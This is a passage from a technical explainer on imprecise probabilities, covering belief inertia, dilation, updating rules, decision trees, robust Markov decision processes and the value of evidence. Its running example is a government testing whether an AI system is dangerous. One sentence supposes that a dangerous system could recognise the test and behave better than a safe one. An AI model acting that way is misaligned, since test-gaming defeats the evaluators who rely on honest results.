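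Vallinder suggests that limiting the ratio of imaginary heads to imaginary tails could restore learning, but this does not seem to be enough. A starting range of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to ratios between 2/3 and 3/2, and the function just described has a ratio of 0.8, so it would remain in the set. Limiting the total number of imaginary flips does work, and Walley's $s$ is such a limit.

Inertia is a more serious problem the more often people should start with such wide ranges. Vallinder thinks some defenders of imprecise probabilities are committed to starting with them nearly always. If a credal set must include every function compatible with the evidence, then a person with no evidence must begin with a maximally wide range for every proposition that is neither necessary nor impossible. Inertia would then affect almost all of that person's beliefs. Vallinder concludes that these defenders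 should give up the requirement and accept that the choice of starting set is partly subjective, which weakens one of their main arguments against single probabilities.

Walley was less troubled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought an uninformative starting point naturally leads to an uninformative conclusion, and noted that ranges slightly short of the maximum can lead to reasonable results. The policy example supports him, since if $p$ could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, five positive tests in a row would raise the lower end to 0.91. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, likewise argues that inertia is not an issue for a large class of credal sets. A newer objection comes from Xu (2025), who argues in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* that inertia can make a person's opinions depend on whether they first thought of a possibility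 before or after the evidence arrived, even if they end up with the same evidence and the same possibilities in mind.

### Evidence that widens the range whatever it is

In the urn examples so far, the bettor knew what each urn contained. Bradley and Steele also consider a bettor who knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that there are ten black and ten white marbles in total. A fair coin toss again selects the urn. If urn X has $k$ black marbles, urn Y has $10-k$, and the probability of drawing a black one is

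$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{k}{10}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{10-k}{10}=\tfrac12$$

whatever $k$ is. Then the bettor learns which urn the toss selected.

| Black marbles in X | Probability of black beforehand | After learning that the urn is X | After learning that the urn is Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Before the news, every function gives black a probability of exactly 0.5. Afterwards, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, whether the urn is X or Y. (With whole marbles, only multiples of 0.1 are possible, but Bradley and Steele use the full interval for simplicity.) Decision theorists call this widening dilation. A bet on black that had one expected value now has a range of them.

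How learning the urn changes the probabilities depends on which part of the set-up is unknown. If the bettor knew that X held eight black marbles and Y two, but knew nothing about how the urn was chosen, the probability of black would initially range from 0.2 to 0.8. Learning which urn it was would narrow this to exactly 0.8 for X or 0.2 for Y.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, give a short proof of one of its main results. Suppose that every possible result of an observation widens the range for an event $A$. Let $e$ be one of the results, and let $p$ be the function that gives $A$ its lowest probability after $e$. Then

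$$p(A\mid e)=\underline{P}(A\mid e)\;<\;\underline{P}(A)\;\le\;p(A),$$

where $\underline{P}$ is the lowest probability in the credal set. So under this function, $e$ is evidence against $A$. By the same reasoning, $e$ is evidence for $A$ under the function that gives $A$ its highest probability after $e$. Dilation therefore requires functions that disagree about whether the result counts for or against the event. The name "X" counts in favour of black if $k$ is above 5 and against it if $k$ is below 5. If the event and the result are independent under every function, dilation is impossible.

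Such disagreement is necessary for dilation but does not always produce it. Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed an exact test for when dilation occurs, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021) found exceptions to it in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*.

The government's test cannot cause dilation, because a positive result is evidence of danger under every function. A test of doubtful reliability could cause it. Suppose such a test's accuracy might be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever the starting value of $p$, perhaps because a dangerous system could recognise the test and behave better than a safe one. A positive or a negative result could then multiply the odds of danger by anything from 3/7 to 7/3. Either result would widen the range of $p$ from 0.1–0.4 to 0.045–0.609, and all three policies would be E-admissible.

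The philosopher Roger White takes dilation as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. If the bettor knows that their range for black will be 0 to 1 whichever urn they hear named, it seems they should adopt that range already. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the two updated credal sets differ even though their ranges are the same. The function with three black marbles in X gives black 0.3 after one announcement and 0.7 after the other, and its present value of 0.5 is the average of the two. The same is true of every other function, so each one's present value already equals its expected future value.

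White's objection does expose the easy mistake of treating a narrow range as a sign of plentiful evidence. The bettor's initial 0.5 comes from the symmetry of the set-up, before they have seen any marbles.

Pedersen and Wheeler think some alleged examples of dilation come from badly constructed models. If a person knows that an announcement is irrelevant to an event, their credal set should reflect that knowledge, and the range then won't change when they hear the announcement. The bettor has no such knowledge, since for all they know urn X is entirely black.

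### Discarding functions that predicted badly

Pointwise conditioning keeps even the functions that gave the evidence a very low probability. Several alternative rules discard some functions before applying Bayes' rule to the rest. The most drastic is the maximum-likelihood rule, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler considered in 1993. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) defines it as keeping only the functions that gave the evidence the highest probability.

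In the policy example, the probability of a positive result is $0.2+0.6p$, which is highest at $p=0.4$. A positive result therefore leaves only the function with $p=0.4$, and a negative result leaves only the one with $p=0.1$. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) proposes a compromise that shrinks the credal set part of the way towards the functions that best predicted the result. If the set shrinks halfway, a positive result leaves starting values of $p$ from 0.25 to 0.4, and a negative result leaves values from 0.1 to 0.25.

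| Rule | Range of $p$ after a positive result | Range of $p$ after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise conditioning | 0.308 to 0.727 | 0.027 to 0.143 |
| Halfway compromise | 0.571 to 0.727 | 0.027 to 0.077 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.727 | 0.027 |

The maximum-likelihood rule draws far too strong a conclusion from one test. After a negative result, it would leave proceeding as the only permissible policy, even though the test is wrong one time in five. If the government applies the rule after each result, its conclusion also depends on the order of the results. A positive result followed by a negative one leaves $p$ at 0.4, while a negative followed by a positive leaves it at 0.1. If both results arrive together, every function gives the pair the same probability, so the range remains 0.1 to 0.4.

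A milder approach uses a likelihood-ratio test, which discards a function only if the probability it gave to the evidence is below some fraction of the highest. If that fraction is one half, neither result of the government's test would eliminate any value in the 0.1–0.4 range. The same rule would also prevent inertia. If $p$ could be anything strictly between 0 and 1, a positive result would eliminate all starting values below 1/3, and the updated range would run from 2/3 upwards.

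But this rule also excludes more than the evidence justifies. If the danger had a starting probability of 0.1, one positive result should raise it to only 0.308. The rule excludes that possibility after a single result from an imperfect test. It also requires someone to choose the fraction. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* adds that likelihood-ratio updating violates one of the key axioms behind the compromise rule the paper proposes.

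None of these rules prevents dilation in the urn example. Every function gives "the urn is X" a probability of 0.5, so none predicted it better than another, and the rules have no basis for discarding any.

Kyburg's theory does rule out this kind of dilation. According to Pedersen and Wheeler, it always uses the most precise estimate available, which brings it into conflict with Bayes' rule. *Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* argues that Kyburg's system also avoids inertia in a broad range of circumstances. Others look for rules under which every possible result narrows the range, the opposite of dilation. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives conditions under which pointwise conditioning cannot do this, and cites dilation as one motivation for exploring rules that can.

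Bradley and Steele do not think dilation is a good reason to abandon pointwise conditioning. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* partly supports them. It compares pointwise conditioning with two other rules and traces the surprising results to an ambiguity in the model that "cannot be meaningfully resolved by any automated rule". In the urn example, the bettor doesn't know how the black marbles are divided between the urns, and no method of updating on the urn's name can supply that information.

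## Solving decision trees when probabilities are imprecise

In the policy example, whether the government should run its test depends on what it would do after each result. A decision tree sets out a problem like this in order, from the first choice to the final payoffs. It has a decision node wherever the decision maker chooses and a chance node wherever an event determines what comes next.

The government's tree starts with the choice of whether to test. If it doesn't test, it picks one of the three policies and then finds out whether the system is dangerous. If it tests, it sees the result before picking a policy and then finds out whether the system is dangerous. Any fee for the test is subtracted from every payoff on the testing branch.

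### Choosing a whole plan, or working backwards

A plan states in advance what to do after every possible observation. The government has twelve plans, three without the test and nine with it. There are nine with the test because the government can pair any of three policies after a positive result with any of three after a negative one. It could list all twelve plans and apply a decision rule once to the whole list. This is choice among plans, also called the normal form.

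The list of plans soon becomes unmanageable. If the government ran two tests before choosing, it would face four possible pairs of results and 81 plans that use the tests. In general, a tree with $n$ two-way decisions on every path has at least $2^n$ plans.

With a single probability function, one can avoid listing every plan by working backwards. One starts at the last decisions, finds the best option at each, replaces the node with that option's expected value, and moves one step towards the start. With a credal set, several options may survive at a node, so no single expected value can replace it. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, therefore keep a list of surviving sub-plans at each decision node, where a sub-plan is the part of a plan that applies from that node onwards. At the next node back, they combine the survivors and apply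 the rule again to discard those that fail. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions*, extend the method by applying the rule at chance nodes too, and prove when it gives the same answer as applying the rule to the full list of plans.

In the policy example, maximality and E-admissibility permit only pausing after a positive test result, and either proceeding or licensing after a negative one. So only two of the nine testing plans remain to be considered at the first node. Licensing and pausing are the two remaining options without testing, which leaves four plans to compare instead of twelve.

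| Plan | Expected value before any fee | At $p=0.1$ | At $p=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test, license | $6-20p$ | 4 | −2 |
| Don't test, pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then pause if positive, license if negative | $4.8-7.6p$ | 4.04 | 1.76 |
| Test, then pause if positive, proceed if negative | $8-26p$ | 5.4 | −2.4 |

If the test is free, the third plan beats both untested plans throughout the range, although it beats licensing by only 0.04 at $p=0.1$. Both rules then permit only the two testing plans. A large enough fee for the test would make the untested plans permissible again.

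### The walker and the newspaper

Huntley and Troffaes use an example to show how a price enters the calculation. A walker is going to the Lake District tomorrow and must decide whether to take a waterproof. Today's newspaper has a weather forecast and costs $c$. The forecast is for rain with probability 0.6. Rain follows with probability 0.7 after a forecast of rain and 0.2 after a dry forecast. The table gives the payoffs of the six plans before subtracting the price of the newspaper, with the probability of each case at the top of its column.

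| Plan | Rain forecast, rain (0.42) | Rain forecast, dry (0.18) | Dry forecast, rain (0.08) | Dry forecast, dry (0.32) | Expected value after price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paper, waterproof | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| No paper, no waterproof | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Paper, follow the forecast | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 | $13.7-c$ |
| Paper, waterproof anyway | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 | $12.5-c$ |
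| Paper, no waterproof anyway | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 | $12.5-c$ |
| Paper, do the opposite | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 | $11.3-c$ |

With these exact probabilities, the forecast is worth 13.7 − 12.5 = 1.2. The walker should buy the paper if it costs less than that.

Now suppose the walker trusts the figures only up to a point. With probability 0.9 they are right, and with probability 0.1 the weather and the forecast follow some other distribution, about which the walker knows nothing. Statisticians call this a contamination model. If $p_0$ is the original probability function, the lower expectation of any gamble $X$ is

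$$\underline{E}(X)=0.9\,E_{p_0}(X)+0.1\,\min X$$

and the upper expectation has the maximum in place of the minimum.

Huntley and Troffaes apply maximality, starting from the last decisions in the tree. Without the newspaper, taking the waterproof is worth 5 more than leaving it if it rains and 5 less if it doesn't. The expected advantage of taking it is zero under $p_0$ but ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 over the full set of probabilities, so maximality rules out neither choice.

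After a forecast of rain, the lowest expected advantage of the waterproof is

$$\frac{0.9\times 5\times(0.42-0.18)-0.1\times 5}{0.9\times 0.6+0.1}=\frac{0.58}{0.64}\approx 0.91.$$

This is positive, so the walker should take it. The same calculation for a dry forecast gives $0.58/0.46$, or about 1.26, in favour of leaving it at home. Following the forecast is therefore the only surviving sub-plan for a walker who has bought the paper.

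That leaves three plans at the first node. Following the forecast differs from always taking the waterproof only when the forecast is dry, in which case it gains 5 if the day is dry and loses 5 if it rains. The expected gain is 1.2 under $p_0$. With contamination it lies between 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.58 and 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.58. The comparison with never taking the waterproof happens to give the same two figures. So the results are:

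- If the paper costs less than 0.58, the walker must buy it and follow the forecast.
- If it costs more than 1.58, the walker must not buy it, and may take the waterproof or leave it.
- At any price in between, all three plans are permissible.

A range of undecided prices, 1 wide, has replaced the exact value of 1.2. Each additional percentage point of contamination widens the range by 0.1. Its lower end reaches zero at about 19% contamination, and beyond that the forecast no longer determines what to wear.

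When the probabilities were exact, any bonus for leaving the waterproof at home would have been enough to decide the choice for a walker without the paper. With 10% contamination, the bonus would have to exceed 0.5.

Passing only the range of expected values for each surviving sub-plan back through the tree is simpler, but it can lose information needed to compare plans. In the newspaper example, at a price of 0.30, buying the paper and following the forecast is worth between 12.53 and 14.03, while always taking the waterproof is worth between 12.25 and 12.75. The ranges overlap, although following the forecast is better by at least 0.28 under every probability function. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) gives another tree where this shortcut fails for both maximality and E-admissibility. It also shows that the shortcut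 works for interval dominance and Γ-maximin, which use only the ends of each range, provided that the bounds at one chance node don't depend on the probabilities at another.

### When the two methods agree

For the walker, working backwards gives the same answer as applying maximality to all six plans. Huntley and Troffaes prove that a decision rule will give the same answer by both methods on every tree if, and only if, it meets four conditions:

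- If two options pay the same whenever an event happens, then after that event the rule permits both or neither. (There is an exception for options that could not belong to any permissible plan.)
- Deleting options that the rule rejects does not change which of the others it permits.
- If the rule rejects an option from a menu, it still rejects that option when the menu grows.
- Suppose several plans differ only in what they do after a certain event. If the rule rejects an option after the event, it also rejects the plan that contains that option.

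All four decision rules meet the first three conditions, but only some meet the last, the condition that makes it safe to discard a sub-plan without looking at the rest of the tree.

Maximality meets it for a simple reason. Suppose that after event $A$, option $X$ is better than option $Y$ by at least $\delta$ under every probability function, where $\delta$ is positive. Take two plans that are identical except that one chooses $X$ after $A$ and the other chooses $Y$. Whatever they do outside $A$ cancels out, so the difference between them is

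$$p(A)\,E_p(X-Y\mid A)\;\ge\;\underline{P}(A)\,\delta\;>\;0\quad\text{for every }p\in\mathcal{P}.$$

The plan with $X$ therefore beats the plan with $Y$ under every function, and maximality rejects the plan with $Y$.

The last step requires the lower probability of $A$ to be positive. If some function gives $A$ a probability of zero, the two plans tie under that function. Choosing among plans can then permit a plan that prescribes something foolish after $A$, while working backwards rules it out. The same thing happens with a single probability function, so imprecision is not the cause.

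The result for ordinary expected value also holds for E-admissibility. If a plan is E-admissible, it is the best plan overall by some probability function $p$. Each of its sub-plans must then be best by $p$ at its own node, since otherwise a better sub-plan would improve the whole. So working backwards never discards any part of an E-admissible plan. It may keep too much at first, because sub-plans in different branches may be best by different functions. The comparison at the first node removes any combination that is not best by any one function.

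### Why the other two rules fail

Interval dominance violates the fourth condition. In Huntley and Troffaes's counterexample, event $A$ has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, and an independent event $B$ has a probability of exactly 1/2. The decision maker chooses between $X$ and $Y$ if $B$ happens and receives $Z$ otherwise.

| | If $A$ | If not $A$ | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
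| $X$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| $Z$ | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Plan: $X$ if $B$, otherwise $Z$ | | | 1 | 2 |
| Plan: $Y$ if $B$, otherwise $Z$ | | | 1.5 | 3 |

After $B$, even the lowest expected value of $Y$ is above that of $X$, so the rule rejects $X$. But the plan that includes $X$ has an upper expectation of 2, and the plan that includes $Y$ has a lower expectation of 1.5, so interval dominance permits both plans when they appear on a list. $Z$ is irrelevant to the choice, but its wide range makes the plans' expectation intervals overlap, even though $Y$ has an advantage of at least 1 after $B$.

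This failure is fairly harmless. Working backwards with interval dominance yields only plans that the rule would also permit on the full list, though it may leave some of those out. Interval dominance also still works as a first screen. Huntley and Troffaes prove that if one works backwards with it and then applies maximality or E-admissibility once to the remaining plans, the result is exactly the set of plans that the second rule would permit on the full list.

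Γ-maximin fails more seriously in a tree that Kikuti and colleagues adapt from Seidenfeld. The tree uses the options from his earlier example: A pays 1 if event E happens, B pays 1 if it doesn't, and C pays 0.4 for certain. It also includes the toss of a fair coin, independent of E. The first choices include paying 0.40 for a contract that delivers A if the coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, and paying 0.35 to see how the coin lands and then choose among A, B and C.

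The contract is worth 0.5 whatever the probability of E, and 0.10 after subtracting its price. The second choice allows the plan "A on heads, B on tails", which delivers the same thing at a price 0.05 lower, so it is worth 0.15. When applied to whole plans, Γ-maximin selects this plan over the contract. But after the coin has landed, Γ-maximin picks C, as in the earlier example, so someone who works backwards values the second choice at only 0.05. They therefore buy the contract, even though the plan was available and is better by 0.05 under every probability function.

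Someone who chooses step by step might answer that the better plan was never available, since they would not carry it out. Kikuti and colleagues take this view, partly because a person or program with limited time cannot compare every plan. They don't need this argument for maximality and E-admissibility, because choosing step by step then leads to the same plans as comparing whole plans.

### Whether to test for oil

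Such calculations can be hard to get right, as a standard textbook problem shows. A prospector can drill a site for \$70,000. The return is nothing if the hole is dry, \$120,000 if it is wet and \$270,000 if it is soaking. A seismic test costs \$10,000 and reveals no structure (a bad sign), an open structure, or a closed structure (the best sign). The prospector has ten possible plans. Two are to drill or not drill without testing, and the other eight are to test first and then drill only after certain results, which may be all, some or none of the three.

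In 2005, Kikuti and colleagues gave probability intervals for the test results and for the oil after each result, and found three E-admissible plans:

- drill without testing
- test, and drill unless there is no structure
- test, and drill whatever the result

Huntley and Troffaes tightened some of the intervals, because parts of them were incompatible with the others, and worked the problem again.

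| Test result | Probability of the result | Expected profit from drilling |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.183 to 0.222 | −\$9,610 to \$11,510 |
| Open structure | 0.333 to 0.363 | at least \$47,540 |
| Closed structure | 0.444 to 0.454 | at least \$100,730 |

If the test shows an open or closed structure, drilling is the only permissible choice. If it shows no structure, drilling and not drilling are both permissible. Two testing plans therefore remain at the first node. Testing and then always drilling is \$10,000 worse than drilling without the test. Testing and then drilling only if there is a structure saves at most 0.222 × \$9,610, or about \$2,100, which is less than the \$10,000 the test costs. Drilling without testing is the only maximal plan, and so the only E-admissible one.

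Huntley and Troffaes could not identify the source of the disagreement because the earlier paper does not show its calculations. But one of the three plans it lists must be a mistake, because it involves paying for a test and then ignoring the result. That plan cannot be E-admissible under any credal set when drilling without the test is an option.

The corrected intervals don't explain the difference either, since the original ones give the same maximum saving. A better clue is the range of \$25,537 to \$42,626 that the 2005 paper gives for testing and then drilling unless there is no structure. Swapping the probabilities of "no structure" and "closed structure" and reading the rounded decimals as fractions reproduces these figures exactly, but the test still saves at most about \$4,400. The paper's range for drilling without the test, \$20,000 to \$32,000, doesn't match either order of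 the probabilities. The paper probably used different probabilities of oil on the two sides of the tree, so paying for a test appeared to improve the site itself.

Kikuti and colleagues reworked the example with new figures in 2010 and found that only two of the three plans were still E-admissible. Drilling without the test is worth between \$20,000 and \$26,000, and testing first is worth between \$21,750 and \$27,230. In this version, drilling after a bad result has an expected loss of at least \$21,270, so the test has a real chance of saving more than it costs.

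### What the calculations cost

The computation at each node depends on how many sub-plans reach it, so a rule that takes little computation to apply once can take a lot over a whole tree. In the 2010 experiments, a farmer raises a pig for four months and may inject it against a disease after each of three monthly tests. The unknown quantity is the probability that the pig is ill at the start. By the last decision, the farmer has to plan for 32 possible histories of tests and injections.

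| Rule | Plans left, range 0.1–0.2 | Seconds | Plans left, range 0–0.5 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | 1 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| E-admissibility | 2 | 24 | 7 | 585 |
| Maximality | 2 | 18 | did not finish | – |
| Interval dominance | 16 | 90 | did not finish | – |

With the wider range, maximality and interval dominance kept so many sub-plans that the program could not finish. It finished under E-admissibility, because that rule discarded more sub-plans at each stage. When the farmer could remember only the current month's test, the program finished within 24 seconds under every rule, but the plans responded less to the evidence.

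The form of the credal set also affects how hard a tree is to solve. If each chance node has its own separate bounds, linear programs are enough, and Kikuti and colleagues quickly solved trees with up to about ten events. Otherwise the calculations involve products of unknown probabilities, and a solver for that form took minutes with only five events and often failed to reach an answer. These times come from a 2010 desktop computer, but faster hardware only postpones the problem, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. In *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026), a robot's move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Two moves with separate unknown probabilities require four calculations, one for each combination of endpoints, and ten moves would require 1,024. The paper also uses gradient methods, which search the credal set step by step for the best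 or worst expected score.

*Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2019) presents a faster algorithm for finding the maximal options at an individual node. It first sorts the options by expected value under one probability function in the credal set. An option with a lower expected value under this function can't beat a higher one under every function, so half of the comparisons are unnecessary. With 100 options, the maximum number of comparisons falls from 9,900 to 4,950, and if only one option is maximal, 99 are enough. Each comparison can also stop as soon as the sign of its result is clear. In the paper's benchmarks, this algorithm was the fastest in every scenario, and screening with interval dominance first did not make it faster. Whether Troffaes's earlier advice to screen first applies therefore depends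 on which algorithm is used next.

### Decisions that go on and on

Many problems have no natural last decision. A Markov decision process models them as a series of moves between states, in which each action brings a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. If those probabilities are imprecise, recent algorithms mostly look for the policy with the highest lower expectation, which amounts to Γ-maximin applied to whole plans. Researchers call a problem posed this way a robust Markov decision process.

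Such a process can make evidence very valuable. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), one of two actions always leads to a good state that pays 1, and the other always leads to a bad state that pays nothing. The decision maker doesn't know which is which, and faces the same choice every second period. If they ignore the past, they can do no better than toss a coin each time. If they toss a coin once, see where the action leads, and then stick with the good action, they earn full rewards from the second round on. When each period's reward counts for 90% of the previous period's, the worst-case value is 2.37 for the first policy and 4.29 for the second.

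The advantage disappears if the credal set also includes the function under which each action leads to the good state half the time. Under that function, the past is uninformative and every policy is worth 2.37.

Grand-Clément also shows that, with an arbitrary credal set, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. In the proof, an opponent picks the probabilities to keep the decision maker away from the only state that has a reward. The longest possible delay is a tour through every other state, so calculating it would settle whether a network has a route that visits each point exactly once and returns to the start, which is a well-known hard problem. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating the worst case is NP-hard.

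The usual remedy is to assume that the credal set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities out of each state have their own set of possible values and every combination of these values is possible. The worst probabilities can then be found one state at a time, so working backwards is valid again. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) uses a similar structure to calculate the exact smallest and largest expected outcomes of a medical treatment plan. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only rectangular sets allow the standard backward equations in full generality. Some other sets allow them if rewards don't depend on the next state, but each of those gives the same results as some rectangular set.

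Rectangularity makes the calculation easier by adding possibilities that the evidence may exclude. In the policy example, a single value of $p$ determines both how likely a negative result is and how dangerous the system is after one. If the government tests, then pauses after a positive result and proceeds after a negative one, the plan's worst expected value is −2.4. If the two quantities could vary independently within their ranges, the worst expected value would be −3.2, but no value of $p$ produces the combination behind that figure.

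The distortion can be much larger. The full version of Seidenfeld's tree has twelve plans, and E-admissibility rejects most of them. If E can have a different probability at every chance node, E-admissibility rejects only one, as do maximality and interval dominance.

Rules that permit several options have received less attention in these long problems. Kikuti and colleagues left open how a decision maker should choose among the incomparable policies that maximality and E-admissibility would return. There can also be too many of these policies for the list to be useful. For single decisions, *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) proposes rules that return at most $k$ options and examines how far they can stay consistent with maximality. If more than $k$ options are maximal, any such rule must drop some that the evidence has not ruled out.

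## What price evidence is worth under each rule

Maximality and E-admissibility both require the government to use its test if the test is free. Above some fee, deciding without the test also becomes permissible, and above some higher fee, testing becomes impermissible. In the undecided price range between these two fees, the government may either buy the test or decide without it.

The decision rule affects the width of the undecided price range, the prices at which the rule does not settle whether to buy the evidence. Iskandar distinguishes the value of evidence under a stated rule from the range of classical values across the credal set, but develops the value under a rule only for rules that give each plan a single score, such as Γ-maximin. For E-admissibility and maximality, the undecided price range can be used in place of that value.

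In what follows, the decision maker chooses among whole plans, and the evidence costs $c$.

### The range under E-admissibility

The following short derivation is original, but it uses only the definition of E-admissibility. Take any function $p$ in the credal set. Let $W(p)$ be the expected value of the best plan that uses the evidence, before subtracting the price, and let $g(p)$ be the expected value of the best plan that does without it. The classical value of the evidence is $V(p)=W(p)-g(p)$, so under $p$ the best buying plan is better than the best non-buying plan by $V(p)-c$. Write the smallest and largest classical values as

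$$\underline{V}=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V(p),\qquad \overline{V}=\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}}V(p).$$

There are three cases:

- If $c<\underline{V}$, some buying plan is strictly better than every non-buying plan under each function. No non-buying plan is ever best, so the decision maker must buy.
- If $c>\overline{V}$, the same argument applies with the two sides exchanged, and the decision maker must not buy.
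- If $\underline{V}\le c\le\overline{V}$, a non-buying plan is at least tied for best under the function with the smallest value, and a buying plan is at least tied for best under the function with the largest. Both choices are permissible.

Under E-admissibility, the undecided prices range from the smallest classical value to the largest. The argument doesn't require the credal set to be convex. If the set contains just two probability functions, and the evidence is worth 1 under one and 5 under the other, a price of 3 is undecided even though the evidence isn't worth 3 under either.

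For Troffaes's coin, the classical value of seeing the toss before choosing among gambles A, B and C ranges from 1.12 to 1.60. Someone who follows E-admissibility must therefore pay any price below 1.12 and refuse any price above 1.60.

### The price of the government's test

Applying this result to the policy example requires the classical value of the test at every $p$ from 0.1 to 0.4. With the test, the best plan changes at $p=4/23$, or about 0.174, where the two testing plans that remain in the government's decision tree tie. Without the test, the best policy changes at $p=0.3$.

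| $p$ | Best without the test | Best with the test | Classical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 4/23 | license: $6-20p$ | pause if positive, proceed if negative: $8-26p$ | $2-6p$ |
| 4/23 to 0.3 | license: $6-20p$ | pause if positive, license if negative: $4.8-7.6p$ | $12.4p-1.2$ |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | pause: 0 | pause if positive, license if negative: $4.8-7.6p$ | $4.8-7.6p$ |

The classical value starts at 1.40, falls to 0.96 at $p=4/23$, rises to 2.52 at $p=0.3$, and falls again to 1.76 at $p=0.4$. Under E-admissibility, the decision to buy the evidence is therefore undecided at prices from 0.96 to 2.52.

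The value rises and falls because the test has different uses at different levels of danger. A government that would otherwise license gains $12.4p-1.2$ by pausing after a positive result, and this gain grows with $p$. If $p$ is below 4/23, it also gains $3.2-18.4p$ by proceeding after a negative result. At 4/23 the second gain reaches zero while the first is still small. When $p$ is above 0.3, the government would otherwise pause, so the test helps only by showing when it can license instead, which it does less often as the danger increases.

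The fee also affects which plans are permissible on each side of the choice. Every testing plan in the next table pauses after a positive result.

| Fee | E-admissible without testing | E-admissible with testing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.96 | none | proceed or license if negative |
| 0.96 to 1.40 | license | proceed or license if negative |
| 1.40 to 1.76 | license | license if negative |
| 1.76 to 2.52 | license, pause | license if negative |
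| Above 2.52 | license, pause | none |

At a fee of 1.50, the government may license without testing, but it may not pause without testing. Pausing is worth 0, while testing first and licensing after a negative result is worth at least 0.26 after the fee, whatever $p$ is. Pausing would be permissible if no test were available, so the availability of a test at this price rules out pausing without testing, even if the government never buys the test.

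### Where the smallest and largest values lie

The credal set in the policy example has two corners, $p=0.1$ and $p=0.4$. (A corner is a probability function that is not a weighted average of others in the set.) The classical values at these corners are 1.40 and 1.76. An analyst who calculated only these two would miss both the lowest and the highest values in the set, and would report a range less than a quarter as wide as the true one.

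For perfect information, which in this example means learning for certain whether the system is dangerous, the corners are more reliable. Iskandar proves that the classical value of perfect information is concave over the credal set: mixing two functions never gives a value below the corresponding average of their two values. The proof works with the loss from having chosen an option without knowing the state. For option $a$ in state $s$, this loss is

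$$D_a(s)=\max_b u(b,s)-u(a,s),$$

and the value of perfect information is the smallest expected loss that any option offers:

$$V_{\text{perfect}}(p)=\min_a E_p(D_a).$$

Each expected loss is linear in the probabilities, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave. In the policy example, licensing loses 4 if there is no danger and 14 if there is, pausing loses 10 or 0, and proceeding loses 0 or 90. The value of perfect information is therefore the smallest of $4+10p$, $10-10p$ and $90p$, where $p$ is the probability of danger. It is 5 at $p=0.1$, rises to 7 at $p=0.3$ and falls to 6 at $p=0.4$.

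A concave function reaches its minimum at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to find the smallest value. Its maximum can lie anywhere, and here it lies where licensing and pausing tie, because learning which option is better helps most when the two look equally good. When the credal set has finitely many corners, a linear program finds the maximum.

The same formula limits the width of the range. Iskandar shows that the width is at most the largest swing in any option's loss multiplied by the distance between the two functions in the set that are furthest apart. Without proceeding, which is never the best choice between 0.1 and 0.4, each remaining option's loss varies by 10. Those two functions are 0.3 apart, so the width can't exceed 3, and the actual width is 2.

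The concavity result fails for imperfect tests. With perfect information, the best response to each state is the same under every probability function. After a result from an imperfect test, the best response can depend on the function, as it does here after a negative result, and this adds upward bends to the graph. The graph of the government's test has one at $p=4/23$, where it is lowest.

In Iskandar's own example of partial information, the value is zero at both corners and 5/14, about 0.36, between them, so checking only the corners would suggest that the information is worthless. He also shows that the largest value lies at a corner if one option is the best uninformed choice throughout the credal set. In the policy example, licensing is the best uninformed choice for every $p$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the largest value, 2.52, is at the end of that interval, though the smallest is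 in the middle.

### Wider ranges under weaker rules

Maximality requires the government to test only if, for each policy it could adopt without testing, some single testing plan does better at every $p$. The table gives the gains, before the fee, from the two testing plans that matter here.

| Testing plan (both pause if positive) | Gain over licensing untested | Gain over pausing untested |
|---|---|---|
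| License if negative | $12.4p-1.2$: from 0.04 to 3.76 | $4.8-7.6p$: from 1.76 to 4.04 |
| Proceed if negative | $2-6p$: from −0.40 to 1.40 | $8-26p$: from −2.40 to 5.40 |

Of the two untested policies, licensing is harder to rule out. The first testing plan beats it throughout the range only if the fee is below 0.04, and the second doesn't always beat it even when the test is free. Licensing beats the second plan throughout the range when the fee exceeds 1.40, and beats the first when the fee exceeds 3.76. Maximality therefore leaves the choice undecided for fees between 0.04 and 3.76.

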